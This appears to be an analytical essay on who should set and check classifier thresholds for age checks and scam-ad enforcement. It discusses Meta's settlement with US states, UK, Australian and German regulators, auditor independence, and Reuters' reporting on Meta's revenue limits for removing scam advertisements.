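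Operators can game a measured outcome too. Meta's staff realised that Japanese regulators were judging its record on scams by searching its public library of advertisements. They identified the keywords and celebrity names people searched for, repeatedly ran those searches and deleted the apparent scams they found. Eventually they reported finding none for four days in a row. Meta told Reuters that this was not misleading, because it removed the advertisements from both its platforms and the library. The deletions were real, but the search results no longer showed how common scams were among advertisements nobody had searched for. Japan did not introduce the verification law that Meta had feared.

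### How the settlement checks Meta

Meta has a year to apply age assurance, meaning any method of establishing a user's age, to every Facebook and Instagram user in the settling states. If it has not checked a new user's age within 14 days, it must treat that person as a teenager, with a separate set of protections for those who say they are adults. EFF thinks existing users who decline a check will probably be treated the same way. Treating unchecked users as teenagers reverses the default that let many Australian children keep their accounts. Meta must also limit repeated attempts at the check and require a new one when an account's behaviour suggests that a minor evaded the first.

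An accredited third party must test every method each year. An independent auditor can see raw data and internal communications, and reports to a committee of up to six attorney general offices. The auditor leaves after the fifth final report, but most of Meta's duties last ten years, so Meta could spend about half of that time without an auditor.

If a bought method has a current certificate and Meta runs it as the testers did, the states must presume that Meta complies with the accuracy limits. Meta's own methods get no such presumption, although their limits for ages 13 to 15 are looser than those for bought methods. The presumption gives Meta a reason to use methods whose accuracy someone else has measured.

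The settlement gives Meta more discretion over detecting children under 13. Meta must build and test a prototype detection model within a year, provided the states give up certain child-privacy claims over the data it needs. Meta then sets its own "reasonably achievable" target for the following year and explains any shortfall to the auditor. An operator that sets its own target can choose one it already expects to meet, though an auditor with access to internal documents might notice.

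### Duties in words

Britain's Online Safety Act requires age checks on pornography services to be "highly effective" at determining whether a user is a child. *Age Assurance and Children's Access* (2025), a statement by the communications regulator Ofcom, applies the same standard to social networks that need such checks. The standard's four criteria are technical accuracy, robustness, reliability and fairness. Ofcom decided against numerical thresholds "at this time" but may add them later.

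Companies had asked for numbers, as Biometric Update's *Start assessments now and consider age assurance robustness* reports. In 2026, Ofcom and the UK's privacy regulator jointly explained the standard for "highly effective age assurance", but PC Gamer's *UK regulators explain what highly effective age assurance for the Online Safety* found that their explanation still did not cover how to assess the criteria.

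The wording covers failures that a cap can miss. Ofcom's *Guidance on highly effective age assurance* (2025) uses "accuracy" for performance in laboratory tests and "robustness" for performance in actual use, including against tricks that children can easily find. The guidance applies to the whole process, so a process that combines a good classifier with unlimited retries could still fail. It also covers both kinds of error, because a check that treats most adults as children is not "correctly determining whether or not a user is a child".

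The weakness of the "highly effective" standard is that each provider must first judge for itself whether its process meets the criteria, and it may run the tests itself. Ofcom excludes a few methods, such as asking users to state their age. With any other method, a provider could call a check highly effective whether it let through 3% of 15-year-olds or 12%. If the extra children bring in revenue, the provider has a reason to settle for 12% until Ofcom objects.

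Australia's ban on accounts for under-16s requires platforms to take "reasonable steps", with fines of up to A$49.5 million. Howell (2026), in *Is Australian Social Media Age-Gating Working?*, quotes the regulator, eSafety, as assessing "the totality of the steps taken by a platform" and looking at systems rather than individual accounts, so eSafety judges compliance overall instead of testing it against an error rate.

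eSafety blames the platforms for the number of under-16s who kept their accounts. Howell replies that children can get round many of the methods, and that the rest make mistakes in both directions near the age of 16. Both may be right, but a duty in words makes the dispute hard to settle. With a published cap, a tester could at least establish whether a platform's checks were performing as well as the law expected.

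### Charging for missed cases

A penalty has to grow with the number of misses to change the operator's choice of threshold. Suppose an Australian platform has missed 500,000 children and sees a one-in-five chance of paying a single maximum fine. The expected penalty is about A$20 per child. If the fine would be the same for 600,000 children, the next 100,000 misses cost the platform nothing.

The Meta settlement has the same limitation, because the amount does not depend on how many minors Meta misses next year, although a breach of the caps could bring Meta back to court. Reported totals differ because, according to ComplexDiscovery, $16.7 billion covers the child-safety case, $17.1 billion adds older privacy claims, and Meta's own figure of roughly $18 billion includes a separate agreement with Texas.

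About $5.3 billion of Meta's total will be released only if Snap, TikTok and YouTube all adopt a night-time block and a daily time limit, with age checks at least as strict as Meta's and at least five years of audits. Those with annual profits above $10 billion must also take on matching payments. Meta (2026) argues that the protections will be fully effective only if TikTok and YouTube adopt them too. This is plausible, since a teenager who reaches the limit on Instagram can open TikTok. It also suits Meta, which would lose less revenue from each restriction if users had no laxer service to switch to. The contingent money gives the states a reason to pursue Meta's rivals, but none of it depends on Meta's error rate.

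New Mexico stayed out of the settlement and won its own case. The New Mexico Department of Justice's *State of New Mexico v. Meta* (2026) puts the total at $942 million. A jury found 75,000 violations of consumer protection law and imposed the maximum of $5,000 for each, or $375 million. A judge then ruled that Meta's platforms were a public nuisance and added $567 million for young people's mental health, along with five years of supervised reforms. The total comes to about $440 per resident, compared with at most about $60 in the settling states. Each $5,000 penalty was for an unfair or deceptive practice, not for a missed case in which a classifier passed a minor as an adult.

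New Mexico got less on age checks than the settling states. The department lists "rigorous age verification" among the reforms but says the court did not mandate hard age verification and left that choice to the legislature. The judge evidently agreed that the choice was a public one but did not think a court should make it. The state won more in other areas. *Meta's $18 billion settlement leaves out the child protections* (Gioino, 2026) reports the New Mexico attorney general's complaint that the national deal has no direct ban on sexualised chatbot conversations with minors.

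Large penalties do not guarantee that a company will comply with the law. Daily Journal's *Meta's $16.7B deal puts new limits on teens' Facebook, Instagram use* (2026) describes a 2023 Meta slide, shown at the multistate trial, that read "Sometimes we don't comply and accept a fine." The designer who co-authored the slides did not remember writing that line.

In 2023 Taiwan ordered platforms to verify the identity of anyone advertising financial products, and a year later it extended the duty to all advertisers. Meta's staff wrote that the fine would be $180,000 for each unverified scam advertisement. If such an advertisement earned Meta $500, a 1-in-360 chance of the fine would cancel out the revenue. The staff calculated that the fines would exceed Meta's entire profit in Taiwan, and the company rushed to comply. Requiring verification also made the regulators' task easier, because whether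 Meta has verified an advertiser is a matter of record and does not depend on a classifier's score.

Taiwan's digital ministry told Reuters that stricter rules had cut investment scam advertisements by 96% and impersonation scams by 94%. In Meta's own tests in Taiwan and Singapore, verification immediately reduced scam advertising by as much as 29%. The ministry was also scanning advertisements with its own AI system and collecting reports from the public, so Meta's figure is probably closer to the immediate effect of verification alone. Taiwan fined Meta only about $590,000 in 2025, for four violations, so the threat of penalties evidently had more effect than the fines themselves.

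The evidence from Singapore is more limited. Its home affairs ministry said that scammers had persistently used Meta's products more than any other platform, and that the ministry would broaden its verification rules.

Some of the harm also moved abroad. When Taiwan's rules blocked an unverified advertiser, Meta's system showed the same advertisements more often in the other countries the advertiser had chosen. According to an internal document, "revenue was redistributed/rerouted to the remaining target countries", and the harm would follow. Taiwan's law therefore ignored harm to outsiders, which is the fault its supporters find in the operator's threshold. Reuters gives no worldwide total, so the net reduction in scams could be much smaller than 29%.

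Meta's staff concluded that scams would keep moving unless the company enforced verification globally. Meta's policy, described in its documents as "reactive only", was to accept universal verification only where lawmakers required it. A Meta spokesman replied that verification was "not a silver bullet" and that 70% of the company's revenue now came from verified advertisers. But Meta acknowledged in its documents that universal verification would reduce scams, which is good evidence that voluntary action was not enough.

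A penalty can also be too high. In the earlier example, the operator reaches the public's threshold of 0.20 when F is 42. If F were 392, its threshold would fall to 0.025, and it would restrict accounts that were 97% likely to belong to adults. An operator can also leave, so a small jurisdiction can raise F only to a certain point before its residents lose the service. Meta's staff calculated that abandoning Taiwan would be cheaper than disobeying, and Gioino reports that in April 2026 Meta threatened to withdraw its apps from New Mexico rather than comply with a court order.

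### What strict limits cost in privacy and access

A rule that makes platforms catch more minors usually makes them check more adults. EFF objects that the settlement subjects every user to age estimation, which threatens anonymity even when the estimate is correct. The simple formula omits this harm because it counts only harm from errors. In the earlier example, a flawless check was worth 4 units per account to the public when one account in ten belonged to a minor. If one in a hundred does, the check is worth only 0.4 units. If each person's loss of privacy counted as 1 unit, checking everyone would be justified on a service where one account in ten belongs to a minor, but not where one in a hundred does.

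Meta could estimate ages from behaviour it already records, which would spare most adults a face scan or a request for documents. EFF objects that this makes Meta's surveillance of its users part of a legal duty. The settlement requires Meta to delete the data it collects for age checks, but only within an undefined "reasonable period".

An adult whom Meta wrongly treats as a teenager faces a two-hour daily limit and a block from midnight to 6 a.m., and the remedy under the settlement is to appeal. Appeals can create privacy risks. In October 2025 the chat service Discord said a breach at an outside vendor might have exposed the identity documents of about 70,000 users, which the vendor had used to review age appeals. New York's rules partly address this risk by requiring at least one way to check age and one way to appeal without a government document.

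EFF also disputes the assumption that a correct decision does no harm. Teenagers use social media for schoolwork, activism and entertainment, so restricting a 16-year-old whom Meta has correctly identified does some harm. If that harm is 20 and the harm of missing a minor is 40, restriction prevents a net harm of only 20, and the public's best threshold rises from 0.20 to 10 / (10 + 20), or about 0.33. A legislature that considers only the children it might miss will set the threshold too low.

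The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2025) suggested a way to check fewer users' ages. Platforms would turn off addictive feeds and night-time notifications for everyone, and establish a user's age only when that user asked to turn them on. Children who had never been checked would have the protected version, and adults who did not want those features would keep their privacy. Platforms would lose revenue from every adult who never asked. The proposal suits only services that are useful without the restricted features, which include social networks but not pornography sites.

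## The case for independent setting or checking

A legal limit on missed minors works only if somebody counts them honestly, and an operator that profits from them has a reason to undercount. Some people therefore want a body with no share in the revenue to check the operator's threshold, or to choose it. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that outsiders are right to distrust AI companies "checking their own homework", but that society should not rely entirely on governments to have the skill and speed to do the checking. They propose a profession of private auditors, both commercial and non-profit.

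Proposals of this kind give the outsider very different amounts of power.

| What the operator accepts | What the outsider sees | What the outsider decides | What the outsider can compel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing both error rates | The published figures | Nothing | Nothing, unless a law requires publication |
| Confirmation of its threshold and error rates | Internal data, settings and test results | Whether the operator's figures are true | Access to the evidence |
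| Approval of changes | Each proposed change and its expected effect on errors | Whether the change goes ahead | A return to the old threshold |
| A threshold from outside | Error rates at many possible thresholds | The threshold, and with it the cost ratio | Use of that threshold |
| An outsider running the classifier | Each user's data and score | Each case | Action on the result |

### Publishing and confirming the error rates

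Publishing error rates would burden the operator least. New York's rules for age checks require certification reports to include both error rates, but the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *As Age Assurance Moves Into Practice* notes that nobody has to make the reports public. The institute wants them published so that researchers can judge whether the rules work. With both rates, readers could also judge a change like Anthropic's August update to its biology classifier, which the company announced without giving a miss rate.

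Brundage and colleagues think publishing safety details is not enough, because companies have good reasons to keep many of them confidential and outsiders need expertise to interpret them. For example, publishing a list of the dangerous requests that a classifier misses would help attackers, but an auditor could study the list in private and publish only a conclusion.

The proposal describes four levels of assurance. At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides. At the highest, the auditor can rule out significant deception by the company. The proposal recommends the lowest level for advanced AI generally and the second for the leading companies, and describes the top two as not yet feasible. An auditor working at either recommended level could therefore still miss a determined deception. The proposal also covers whole companies, including protection against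 theft and how managers make safety decisions, so a classifier's threshold would be a small part of any audit.

For age checks, the auditor in Meta's settlement with the states comes closest to this model. In PBS's *With time limits and stronger age checks, Meta's new rules for kids*, Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director turned whistleblower, called the settlement's age-check section "reasonably good" because it includes measurement, independent testing and goals. He wants Meta "measured on effectiveness, not effort".

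Confirming the figures does not show that the threshold is a good one. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors compare a company's practices with regulations, industry practice and the company's own policies. If no regulation applies and the whole industry is lax, an operator that declares a threshold of 0.77 and reports its errors correctly would pass.

### Approving changes

Audits also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, as the company updates its model or users change their behaviour. They want each certificate to name the model version and safety settings it depends on. The company could still make important changes, but the certificate would then lapse or drop a level until the auditor had reviewed them.

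A stricter rule would bar the operator from moving the threshold until the outsider agreed. Similarly, an aviation organisation must apply to amend its approval when a change means it no longer meets the requirements. But AI companies update their systems far more often, and experts have not agreed on how big a change should trigger a review.

Requiring independent approval would delay threshold changes. The UK's Age Check Certification Scheme takes 4 to 12 weeks for most applicants. If Anthropic had needed a similarly long approval before loosening its biology safeguards on August 7, students would have waited until September or October for the better model to answer their coursework questions. Delaying a stricter threshold could be worse, because an operator that discovers a new kind of scam should not have to wait a month to lower its threshold.

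A rule could require advance approval only for changes that increase missed cases. Operators could then tighten the threshold quickly but loosen it only slowly, so false alarms would tend to build up. Alternatively, the operator could make any change at once and submit it for review within a fixed period. This seems the better compromise, although the operator would profit from a bad change until the reviewer reversed it.

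### Setting the threshold

The argument for going further starts from the same value judgement as the case for legal limits. In *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*, Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024) write that a company's safety engineers and managers should not decide alone which risks are acceptable. In mature fields, engineers can sometimes look up a threshold in a technical standard that the legislator has approved, but no such standard exists for the newest general-purpose AI models.

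In Germany, an outside regulator already sets a threshold for age checks. The Commission for the Protection of Minors in the Media (KJM) decides which methods websites may use to keep minors away from adult content. In 2022 it approved software from the company Yoti that estimates age from a face, on condition that it pass only users it judged to be over 23, five years above the legal limit of 18. KJM has since cut that buffer to three years. In *German regulator KJM cuts buffer for Yoti's Facial Age Estimation*, an announcement on Yoti's own site, Prendergast attributes the cut to the software's improved accuracy.

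Yoti reports that with the pass mark at 21, 0.6% of 13- to 17-year-olds get through. Assuming the test group had equal numbers at each age, that is at most 3% of 17-year-olds, compared with the 15% that New York allows. But an 18-year-old whose age the software estimates correctly fails the check and has to prove their age another way. KJM has accepted those false alarms on the adults' behalf. An outside regulator can be as opaque about its reasons as an operator. The announcement gives neither the share of young adults who fail nor the share of minors who passed when the mark was 23, so readers cannot work out the trade-off KJM made.

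An outsider could also set only a minimum standard. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) propose this for the level of dangerous ability at which an AI company must add safeguards to a model or restrict its release. Their argument about competition also applies to age checks, although their proposal does not concern classifier scores. If one company adopts a weaker threshold, its rivals come under pressure to match it. A common minimum with a shared method of measurement reduces that pressure and leaves each company free to be stricter.

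Anterola and colleagues say that outsiders could compare and audit companies against such floors now, but that enforcement would need an oversight body with the power to audit and impose consequences. That body would also need data. For cyberattacks, they estimate yearly harm by multiplying the number of attacks, the chance that each succeeds, and the damage per success, then subtracting the harm that would occur without AI. They use an estimate of about $500 billion a year for cybercrime damage without AI, with a plausible range of $100 billion to $1 trillion, and supply their own illustrative values for many of the other inputs. They found too little evidence to set a floor for biological weapons.

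### Running the classifier

Outside companies already run many age checks. The website sends the user to a provider, which examines a face or a document and returns an answer such as "over 18". The website doesn't have to see the document, which is good for privacy.

A website that buys age checks from an outside provider may still influence the threshold. The international standard for age assurance, ISO/IEC 27566-1 (*Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection*, 2025), allows the website and the provider to negotiate specific settings. The provider may also lose the contract if it turns away too many paying customers. A website that runs its own software with KJM's buffer therefore has less freedom than one that buys its checks elsewhere and negotiates the setting.

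A public agency, such as the Taiwanese ministry that scans advertisements itself, would not depend on the operator for business. But advertisements are public, and an agency that ran a chatbot's classifier would have to read people's private conversations.

### What an age-check certificate covers

The UK scheme certifies age checks against ISO/IEC 27566-1. According to ACCS's *ISO 27566-1 Certification*, applicants first write a statement of how their service works, including its methods and its privacy and security protections. The scheme's auditors review the documents, test components such as facial age estimation, examine how the service performs in real conditions and look for weaknesses attackers could exploit. They then judge whether the applicant's practice matches what it promised.

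Both the companies that sell age checks and the platforms that use them can apply for certification. A vendor's certificate covers the vendor's product. Biometric Update's *Veratad among first certified to ISO 27566 age assurance standard* reports that Veratad was one of the first companies to obtain one, for its VX platform. The public cannot learn from that certificate which settings Veratad's customers choose. If a social network applies for its own certificate, its statement must describe any configuration settings it uses, which should include the threshold.

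Even then, the standard sets no maximum error rate. It leaves requirements to "policy makers", and a policy maker may be a department of the company itself. An operator could in principle get a lenient threshold certified by describing it accurately.

The standard is also weak on which errors a company must report. Companies must state the accuracy of each configuration, defined as the share of all results that are correct, but the standard only recommends that they report missed minors and wrongly rejected adults separately. Suppose 100 of 1,000 users are minors, and a check wrongly passes 40 of them and wrongly stops 9 of the 900 adults. With 49 mistakes, it is 95.1% accurate. A Utah law that a court has blocked would require overall accuracy of 95%, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*. If Utah calculated accuracy this way, a check that missed four in ten minors could comply.

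Other parts of the standard do protect minors. A system that only asks users to state their age counts as ineffective, and one that breaks down must refuse access by default. New York is more lenient in a related situation. If every method the platform offers gives an inconclusive result, it may presume that the user is an adult unless it knows otherwise.

New York's certification covers each method separately, which leaves a gap that the Knight-Georgetown Institute wants future rules to close. Suppose a platform offers two methods, each of which passes 8% of 16-year-olds, the most that New York allows. If a 16-year-old who fails one can try the other, and the results are independent, about 15% will pass, nearly twice the limit for a single method.

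### Who chooses and pays the outsider

The most serious objection to private auditing is that the operator often hires the auditor. An auditor who wants the next contract may then share the operator's interest in a lenient finding. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) made this argument about AI in *Outsider Oversight*, which compares audit schemes in fields from toy safety to nursing homes. In six of the ten third-party schemes, the company under audit selects and pays the auditor. In the other four, the regulator selects and pays the auditors, who are public officials.

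Raji and colleagues conclude that a third-party audit may be "functionally indistinguishable" from a company auditing itself if the company controls the scope and the access, and little happens afterwards. They cite HireVue, which sells software for assessing job applicants. It commissioned an audit, controlled its scope and made people sign a non-disclosure agreement before they could read the results. They also cite research on vehicle tests, which found that car owners who could choose their inspector favoured lenient ones. Stronger evidence comes from a randomised trial with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat and from credit ratings that a regulator assigned.

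The UK scheme has some of these features. It gives applicants a quotation, and before the main audit it identifies gaps and advises on how to close them. Those who fail normally get time to fix the problems. This probably improves many age checks, since a vendor that learns of a weakness can repair it. But the scheme then judges work it has advised on, for a client that pays it. Auditors who sell other services to their clients have a worse version of this problem. Raji and colleagues recall that the energy company Enron paid Arthur Andersen for both auditing and consulting before its accounting scandal.

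According to Biometric Update's *First international standard on age assurance sees publication*, the scheme's head, Tony Allen, helped write the international standard. His organisation now sells certification against it. NetChoice, a trade group for online platforms, complains that the scheme and the vendors who praised New York's rules profit from those rules. They do, though NetChoice represents companies that would bear the cost. A certifier gains from any rule that requires certificates, whether the thresholds are strict or lax, but it has a reason to be lenient because a client who fails may go elsewhere.

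Supporters of auditing mostly accept that auditors can have reasons to please the companies they audit, and propose ways to reduce the problem. Brundage and colleagues say that an auditor's payment should never depend on its findings, but that the auditor could still hope for future work or continued access. They would bar lead auditors from owning shares in the company and require waiting periods for people who move between companies and auditors. They also want standard contracts, so that companies cannot shop around for favourable terms.

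Other professions often treat a client as a threat to independence if it provides more than 10% or 15% of an auditor's fees. An auditor whose clients all paid the same fees would need at least eleven clients to stay below 10%, or seven to stay below 15%. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that this may be difficult with so few leading AI companies. Thousands of websites need age checks, so an auditor of those checks could meet either limit more easily.

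A more thorough remedy is to stop the operator from choosing and paying its own auditor. Raji and colleagues favour having a regulator or accreditation body choose the auditor, or paying auditors from a central fund. They also want an oversight board to discipline bad auditors, like the one the United States created for financial auditors after Enron. Brundage and colleagues suggest that insurers could also pay, since they lose money if they underestimate a risk. This would work better for cyberattacks than for age checks, because an insurer loses nothing on a missed minor unless somebody makes a claim. Brundage and colleagues do not recommend any one model, because there is little evidence on the alternatives.

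### Legal protection and missing data

A certificate can also protect the operator more than the public. The UK scheme tells applicants that certification is "not a legal shield", but also that it provides "strong evidence of due diligence". Meta's settlement goes further and gives the company a presumption of compliance, but only while it runs a certified method the same way the testers did. Other laws could include that condition, so that an operator loses the protection if it changes its threshold. Without that condition, a company could test at a strict setting, operate at a profitable one and still present the certificate in court.

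The remaining objection is that outsiders see only part of the evidence. Raji and colleagues describe a study in which PricewaterhouseCoopers inspections had missed major violations, partly because managers screened the documents and interviews beforehand. Another study, of 205 hospitals in England, found that patients rated them cleaner when inspections took place. More recently, Meta created the same problem by removing scam advertisements from the searches that Japanese regulators were likely to run.

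Outsiders who collect their own data may face legal threats, as researchers at New York University did when they studied how Facebook delivers advertisements. Qualified people are also scarce. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on outside safety evaluations of the most advanced AI.

Supporters reply that a law or settlement can give an auditor access that volunteers lack, as Meta's settlement has done, and that auditors can take samples without warning. This is a good reply for age checks and advertisements, where an auditor can establish the right answer for each sampled case. It is weaker for rare dangers such as biological weapons, because a sample may contain no true cases.

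### Where the three views part

Much of the disagreement is about the factual question of whether revenue affects where operators set their thresholds. If it hardly does, a law or an auditor has little to correct, and the operator's knowledge and speed are good reasons to leave the choice with it. If revenue does move thresholds, somebody has to change the operator's costs or take the choice away from it.

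The case for an independent body also depends on whether auditors are more lenient towards the companies that pay them. If they aren't, the existing certification market needs better standards but not a new source of funding. If they are, a certificate from an auditor the operator pays could be worse than none, because it gives the operator legal protection without a reliable check.

If outsiders can tell whether an operator's errors favour its profits, regulators can punish that bias and auditors can report it. If they cannot, lawmakers would do better to require conduct that anyone can verify, such as checking every advertiser's identity, or to have somebody else run the classifier.

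None of these facts determines how many wrongly restricted adults are as bad as one missed minor, so two people could agree on all the facts and still prefer thresholds of 0.20 and 0.50. People who trust the operator would let it set this ratio, under pressure from its users. Supporters of legal limits want elected lawmakers or their regulators to set it. Some supporters of independent bodies would let experts choose the ratio, while others would only have them check that the operator applies the ratio it has declared.

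## Do revenue and costs move thresholds? Scam advertising and bank alerts

Operators rarely publish their thresholds or their reasons for choosing them, so the best evidence on whether revenue and costs affect thresholds comes from records that companies meant to keep private. Meta stood to lose revenue from scam advertisers if it caught more of them. U.S. Bank had to monitor its customers' transactions for signs of money laundering, and it would have had to pay more investigators to catch more suspicious activity.

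The Meta evidence comes from internal documents that the company's finance, lobbying, engineering and safety staff wrote over four years. The Pulitzer Prizes page *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reprints Reuters' November and December 2025 reports on them. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, told Reuters that the documents "present a selective view that distorts Meta's approach to fraud and scams", and disputed several specific claims.

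### The 95% bar

Before an advertiser bids for a slot on Facebook or Instagram, Meta's automated systems estimate the probability that it is committing fraud. Meta bans the advertiser only if the estimate is at least 95%. A likely scammer with a lower score can keep advertising but must pay more to win an auction, which Meta's staff call a "penalty bid".

If the scores are accurate, a hundred advertisers who score 0.95 include 95 fraudsters and five honest businesses, which gives the earlier ratio of nineteen missed fraudsters to one wrongful ban. Meta does not ban advertisers who score 0.90, so for every hundred of them, it treats ten wrongful bans as worse than 90 missed fraudsters.

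A wrongful ban can cut a small business off from most of its customers, so it should carry some weight. But one fraudster can ruin many people. In March 2025, federal prosecutors in Illinois said the FBI had seized $214 million from the promoters of a single stock scam that reached victims through Facebook and Instagram advertisements. One wrongful ban, which an appeal could reverse, seems less harmful than leaving nineteen fraudsters in business.

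The ratio is only a rough estimate because Meta's scores may be miscalibrated. If only 80% of the advertisers given a score of 0.95 were really fraudsters, the implied ratio would be four to one, and if 99% were, it would be 99 to one. Reuters does not report how the scores compared with what investigators later found.

The penalty bid also changes the best threshold for a ban, because Meta's alternative to a ban was to charge the advertiser more. The earlier example counted 10 units of harm to the public for a false alarm and 40 for a missed case. Suppose a penalty bid does 2 units of harm to an honest advertiser and prevents half of a fraudster's harm. Replacing the penalty with a ban then adds 8 units of harm if the advertiser is honest and prevents 20 if it is a fraudster, so the best threshold for a ban is 8 / (8 + 20), or about 0.29. Without the penalty bid, it would be 0.20. A threshold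 of 0.95 would be justified only if the penalty alone prevented almost 99% of the fraudster's harm.

A penalty bid also costs Meta less than a ban. If a scammer buys 100 advertisements at $1 each, but only 60 when the price rises to $1.50, users see 40% fewer scams while Meta's revenue from the scammer falls by only 10%. Santa Clara County, California, which has sued Meta, alleges in BLB&G's *Santa Clara County Counsel Files Landmark Civil Prosecution* (2026) that the higher price "monetizes deception". Stone said the aim was to make suspicious advertisers less competitive, and that tests in the following months showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower advertising revenue overall. If so, the penalty reduced Meta's revenue, though probably by less than banning the same advertisers would have.

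Meta used the penalty even on an advertiser whose violations it had already confirmed. In 2024, Meta's staff found that more than half the advertisements from Beijing Tengze Technology broke Meta's rules against deceptive practices. The company was among Meta's 200 largest advertisers worldwide, and Meta charged it higher prices instead of dropping it. Meta told Reuters that it later cut ties with the company, but didn't say when.

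### Strikes and definitions

Meta also tolerated more from larger advertisers. According to a 2024 document, a small advertiser had to collect at least eight flags for promoting financial fraud before Meta blocked it. Some bigger spenders, known internally as "High Value Accounts", could collect more than 500 strikes without losing their accounts. Reuters quotes no reply from Meta on these numbers.

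Part of the gap could have an innocent explanation, because businesses that place more advertisements collect more wrongful flags. At the earlier rate of one wrongful flag per hundred advertisements, an honest business that places 50,000 will collect about 500 strikes. A fair comparison would need strikes per advertisement, which Reuters does not give. But Meta's label for these accounts suggests it sorted them by how much they spent. The pattern also fits the earlier formula, in which a self-interested operator needs more evidence to act against an account that brings in more revenue.

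Meta's policies also determined what could count as a missed case. When police in Singapore sent the company 146 examples of scams in autumn 2024, its staff found that only 23% broke Meta's rules. They wrote that the rest violated "the spirit of the policy, but not the letter". These included promotions for fake concert tickets and job advertisements from people posing as large technology companies. If a classifier is trained to apply the same rules, lowering its threshold may not catch such advertisements.

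### The limit on lost revenue

In the first half of 2025, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers could not take actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its total revenue, according to a February document. That is about $135 million out of $90 billion. "We have specific revenue guardrails," the manager responsible wrote. Stone said the figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit.

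In November 2024, Meta's staff estimated that scam advertisements with a higher legal risk, such as those impersonating a brand or a public figure, brought in $3.5 billion every six months. The $135 million allowance was about 4% of that. In practice, it would have covered the removal of more than 4% of this advertising, because when Meta removes one bidder from an auction, it can sell the slot to another.

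Meta's targets partly support Stone's reply. The company planned to cut the share of its revenue from scams, illegal gambling and prohibited goods from 10.1% in 2024 to 7.3% by the end of 2025 and 5.8% in 2027. The first cut, of 2.8 percentage points, is far more than the 0.15% limit, so either Meta expected to replace most of the lost revenue or the limit did not apply to all of its enforcement. Stone also called the 10.1% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate advertisements, but he declined to provide a corrected figure.

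The manager noted that the allowance covered both scam advertisements and "benign" ones that Meta blocked by mistake. A limit on mistaken blocks alone would have protected honest advertisers, but this one also restricted correct blocks. Blocking a scammer used up as much of the allowance as blocking an honest business that spent the same amount, and the calculation left out victims' losses.

Meta's staff expected fines of up to $1 billion, and wrote that the $3.5 billion in revenue almost certainly exceeded "the cost of any regulatory settlement involving scam ads". In the earlier formula, r was greater than F, so a purely self-interested operator would not act even against an advertiser it was certain was a fraudster. Meta did act, however. Stone said that it had removed more than 134 million pieces of scam advertising in 2025 and that user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% in 18 months.

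The company evidently had other reasons to act, such as keeping the trust of users and honest advertisers. In 2022, it told staff to concentrate on scammers who impersonated celebrities and major brands, because these scams could upset public figures and advertisers and so reduce revenue. Other scams were a lower priority. According to the strategy documents, company policy was to act only when regulators forced it to, but Stone denied this.

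### The rise, fall and return of banned advertising from China

Meta's dealings with Chinese advertisers come closest to an experiment, because the company tightened enforcement and then relaxed it within about a year. China blocks Facebook but lets Chinese businesses advertise on it to people abroad. Those businesses brought Meta more than $18 billion in 2024, and Meta calculated that about 19% of that revenue came from advertisements for scams, illegal gambling, pornography and other banned content. In the second half of 2024, a special team cut the share to 9%.

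Late that year the team was asked to pause its work because of an "Integrity Strategy pivot and follow-up from Zuck" (chief executive Mark Zuckerberg), according to one document. Meta then disbanded the team and lifted a freeze on new Chinese advertising agencies, but reimposed the freeze after finding that half of the new agencies' advertising broke its rules. By mid-2025, banned advertisements were back to about 16% of revenue from China. At 2024 revenue, the difference between 9% and 16% is about $1.3 billion a year.

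Stone said that the team was always meant to be temporary and that Zuckerberg did not order it to disband. He said Zuckerberg told staff to redouble their efforts against scams everywhere, including China. Managers had also dropped the goal of bringing Chinese advertising into line with the rest of the world. Stone said this was part of an effort to focus on the most serious harms worldwide.

The halving shows that Meta could catch many more violations when it chose to. Some of the later increase could be due to scammers adapting, but its timing suggests that the relaxation mattered. Stone's explanation would be convincing if harm fell elsewhere by more than it rose in China. The drop in user reports is consistent with that, although users may also stop reporting if Meta does nothing in response. In 2023, Meta's safety staff estimated that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of valid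 reports about fraudulent messages.

In May 2025, Meta staff found that 800 Chinese accounts had generated $28 million in rule-breaking advertisements in a month. More than three-quarters of the spending came from accounts under Meta's partner protections, which keep a flagged advertisement running until a person has reviewed it. One employee asked whether Meta would punish the partners. Another gave the plainest statement of motive, answering no because "the revenue impact is too high". The enforcement team proposed closing only accounts responsible for $2.8 million a month, and first wanted to confirm that colleagues working on advertising growth would not object. Meta replied that the figures were not final and that it had removed many dozens of accounts.

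### What has happened since

Santa Clara County's lawsuit, filed in May, accuses Meta of using its revenue guardrails to block efforts against scams (Insurance Journal, *California County Suing Meta Over Scam Ads*, 2026). In October, Rhode Island became the first US state to bring such a case (Horwitz and Paul, *Rhode Island Sues Meta Over Alleged Tolerance for Scam Advertising*, 2026). Meta called that suit "unfounded" and said it had removed more than 159 million scam advertisements in the past year. Both complaints rely on the documents that Reuters described, so they are not independent confirmation. The lawsuits could produce such confirmation if the courts order Meta to hand over its records.

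Such cases may fail before that point. Law360's *Meta Beats Investors' Suit Over AI-Powered Facebook Scams* reports that a federal judge in California dismissed a proposed class action over investment scams because federal securities law barred the claims. In another case, Meta claims immunity under Section 230, the US law that generally protects platforms from liability for what other people post. MediaPost's *Consumer Federation Battles Meta Over Scam Ads* (2026) reports that the Consumer Federation of America disputes this.

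The European Union has gone further than the American courts. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), published on December 3, faults Meta for failing to detect fake accounts that post scam advertisements in bulk and for giving users poor tools to report them. The preliminary findings support the claim that Meta missed many scams but do not address its motive. Meta "firmly" rejects them, according to ABC News' *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* (2026).

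If the Commission confirms its findings, it can fine Meta up to 6% of worldwide turnover, or more than $12 billion based on 2025 revenue. Meta's staff estimated in late 2024 that advertisements with clear signs of fraud brought in $7 billion a year worldwide. Even the maximum fine would therefore equal less than two years of that revenue, and it would affect Meta's decisions most if the company expected further fines.

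### U.S. Bank's alert caps

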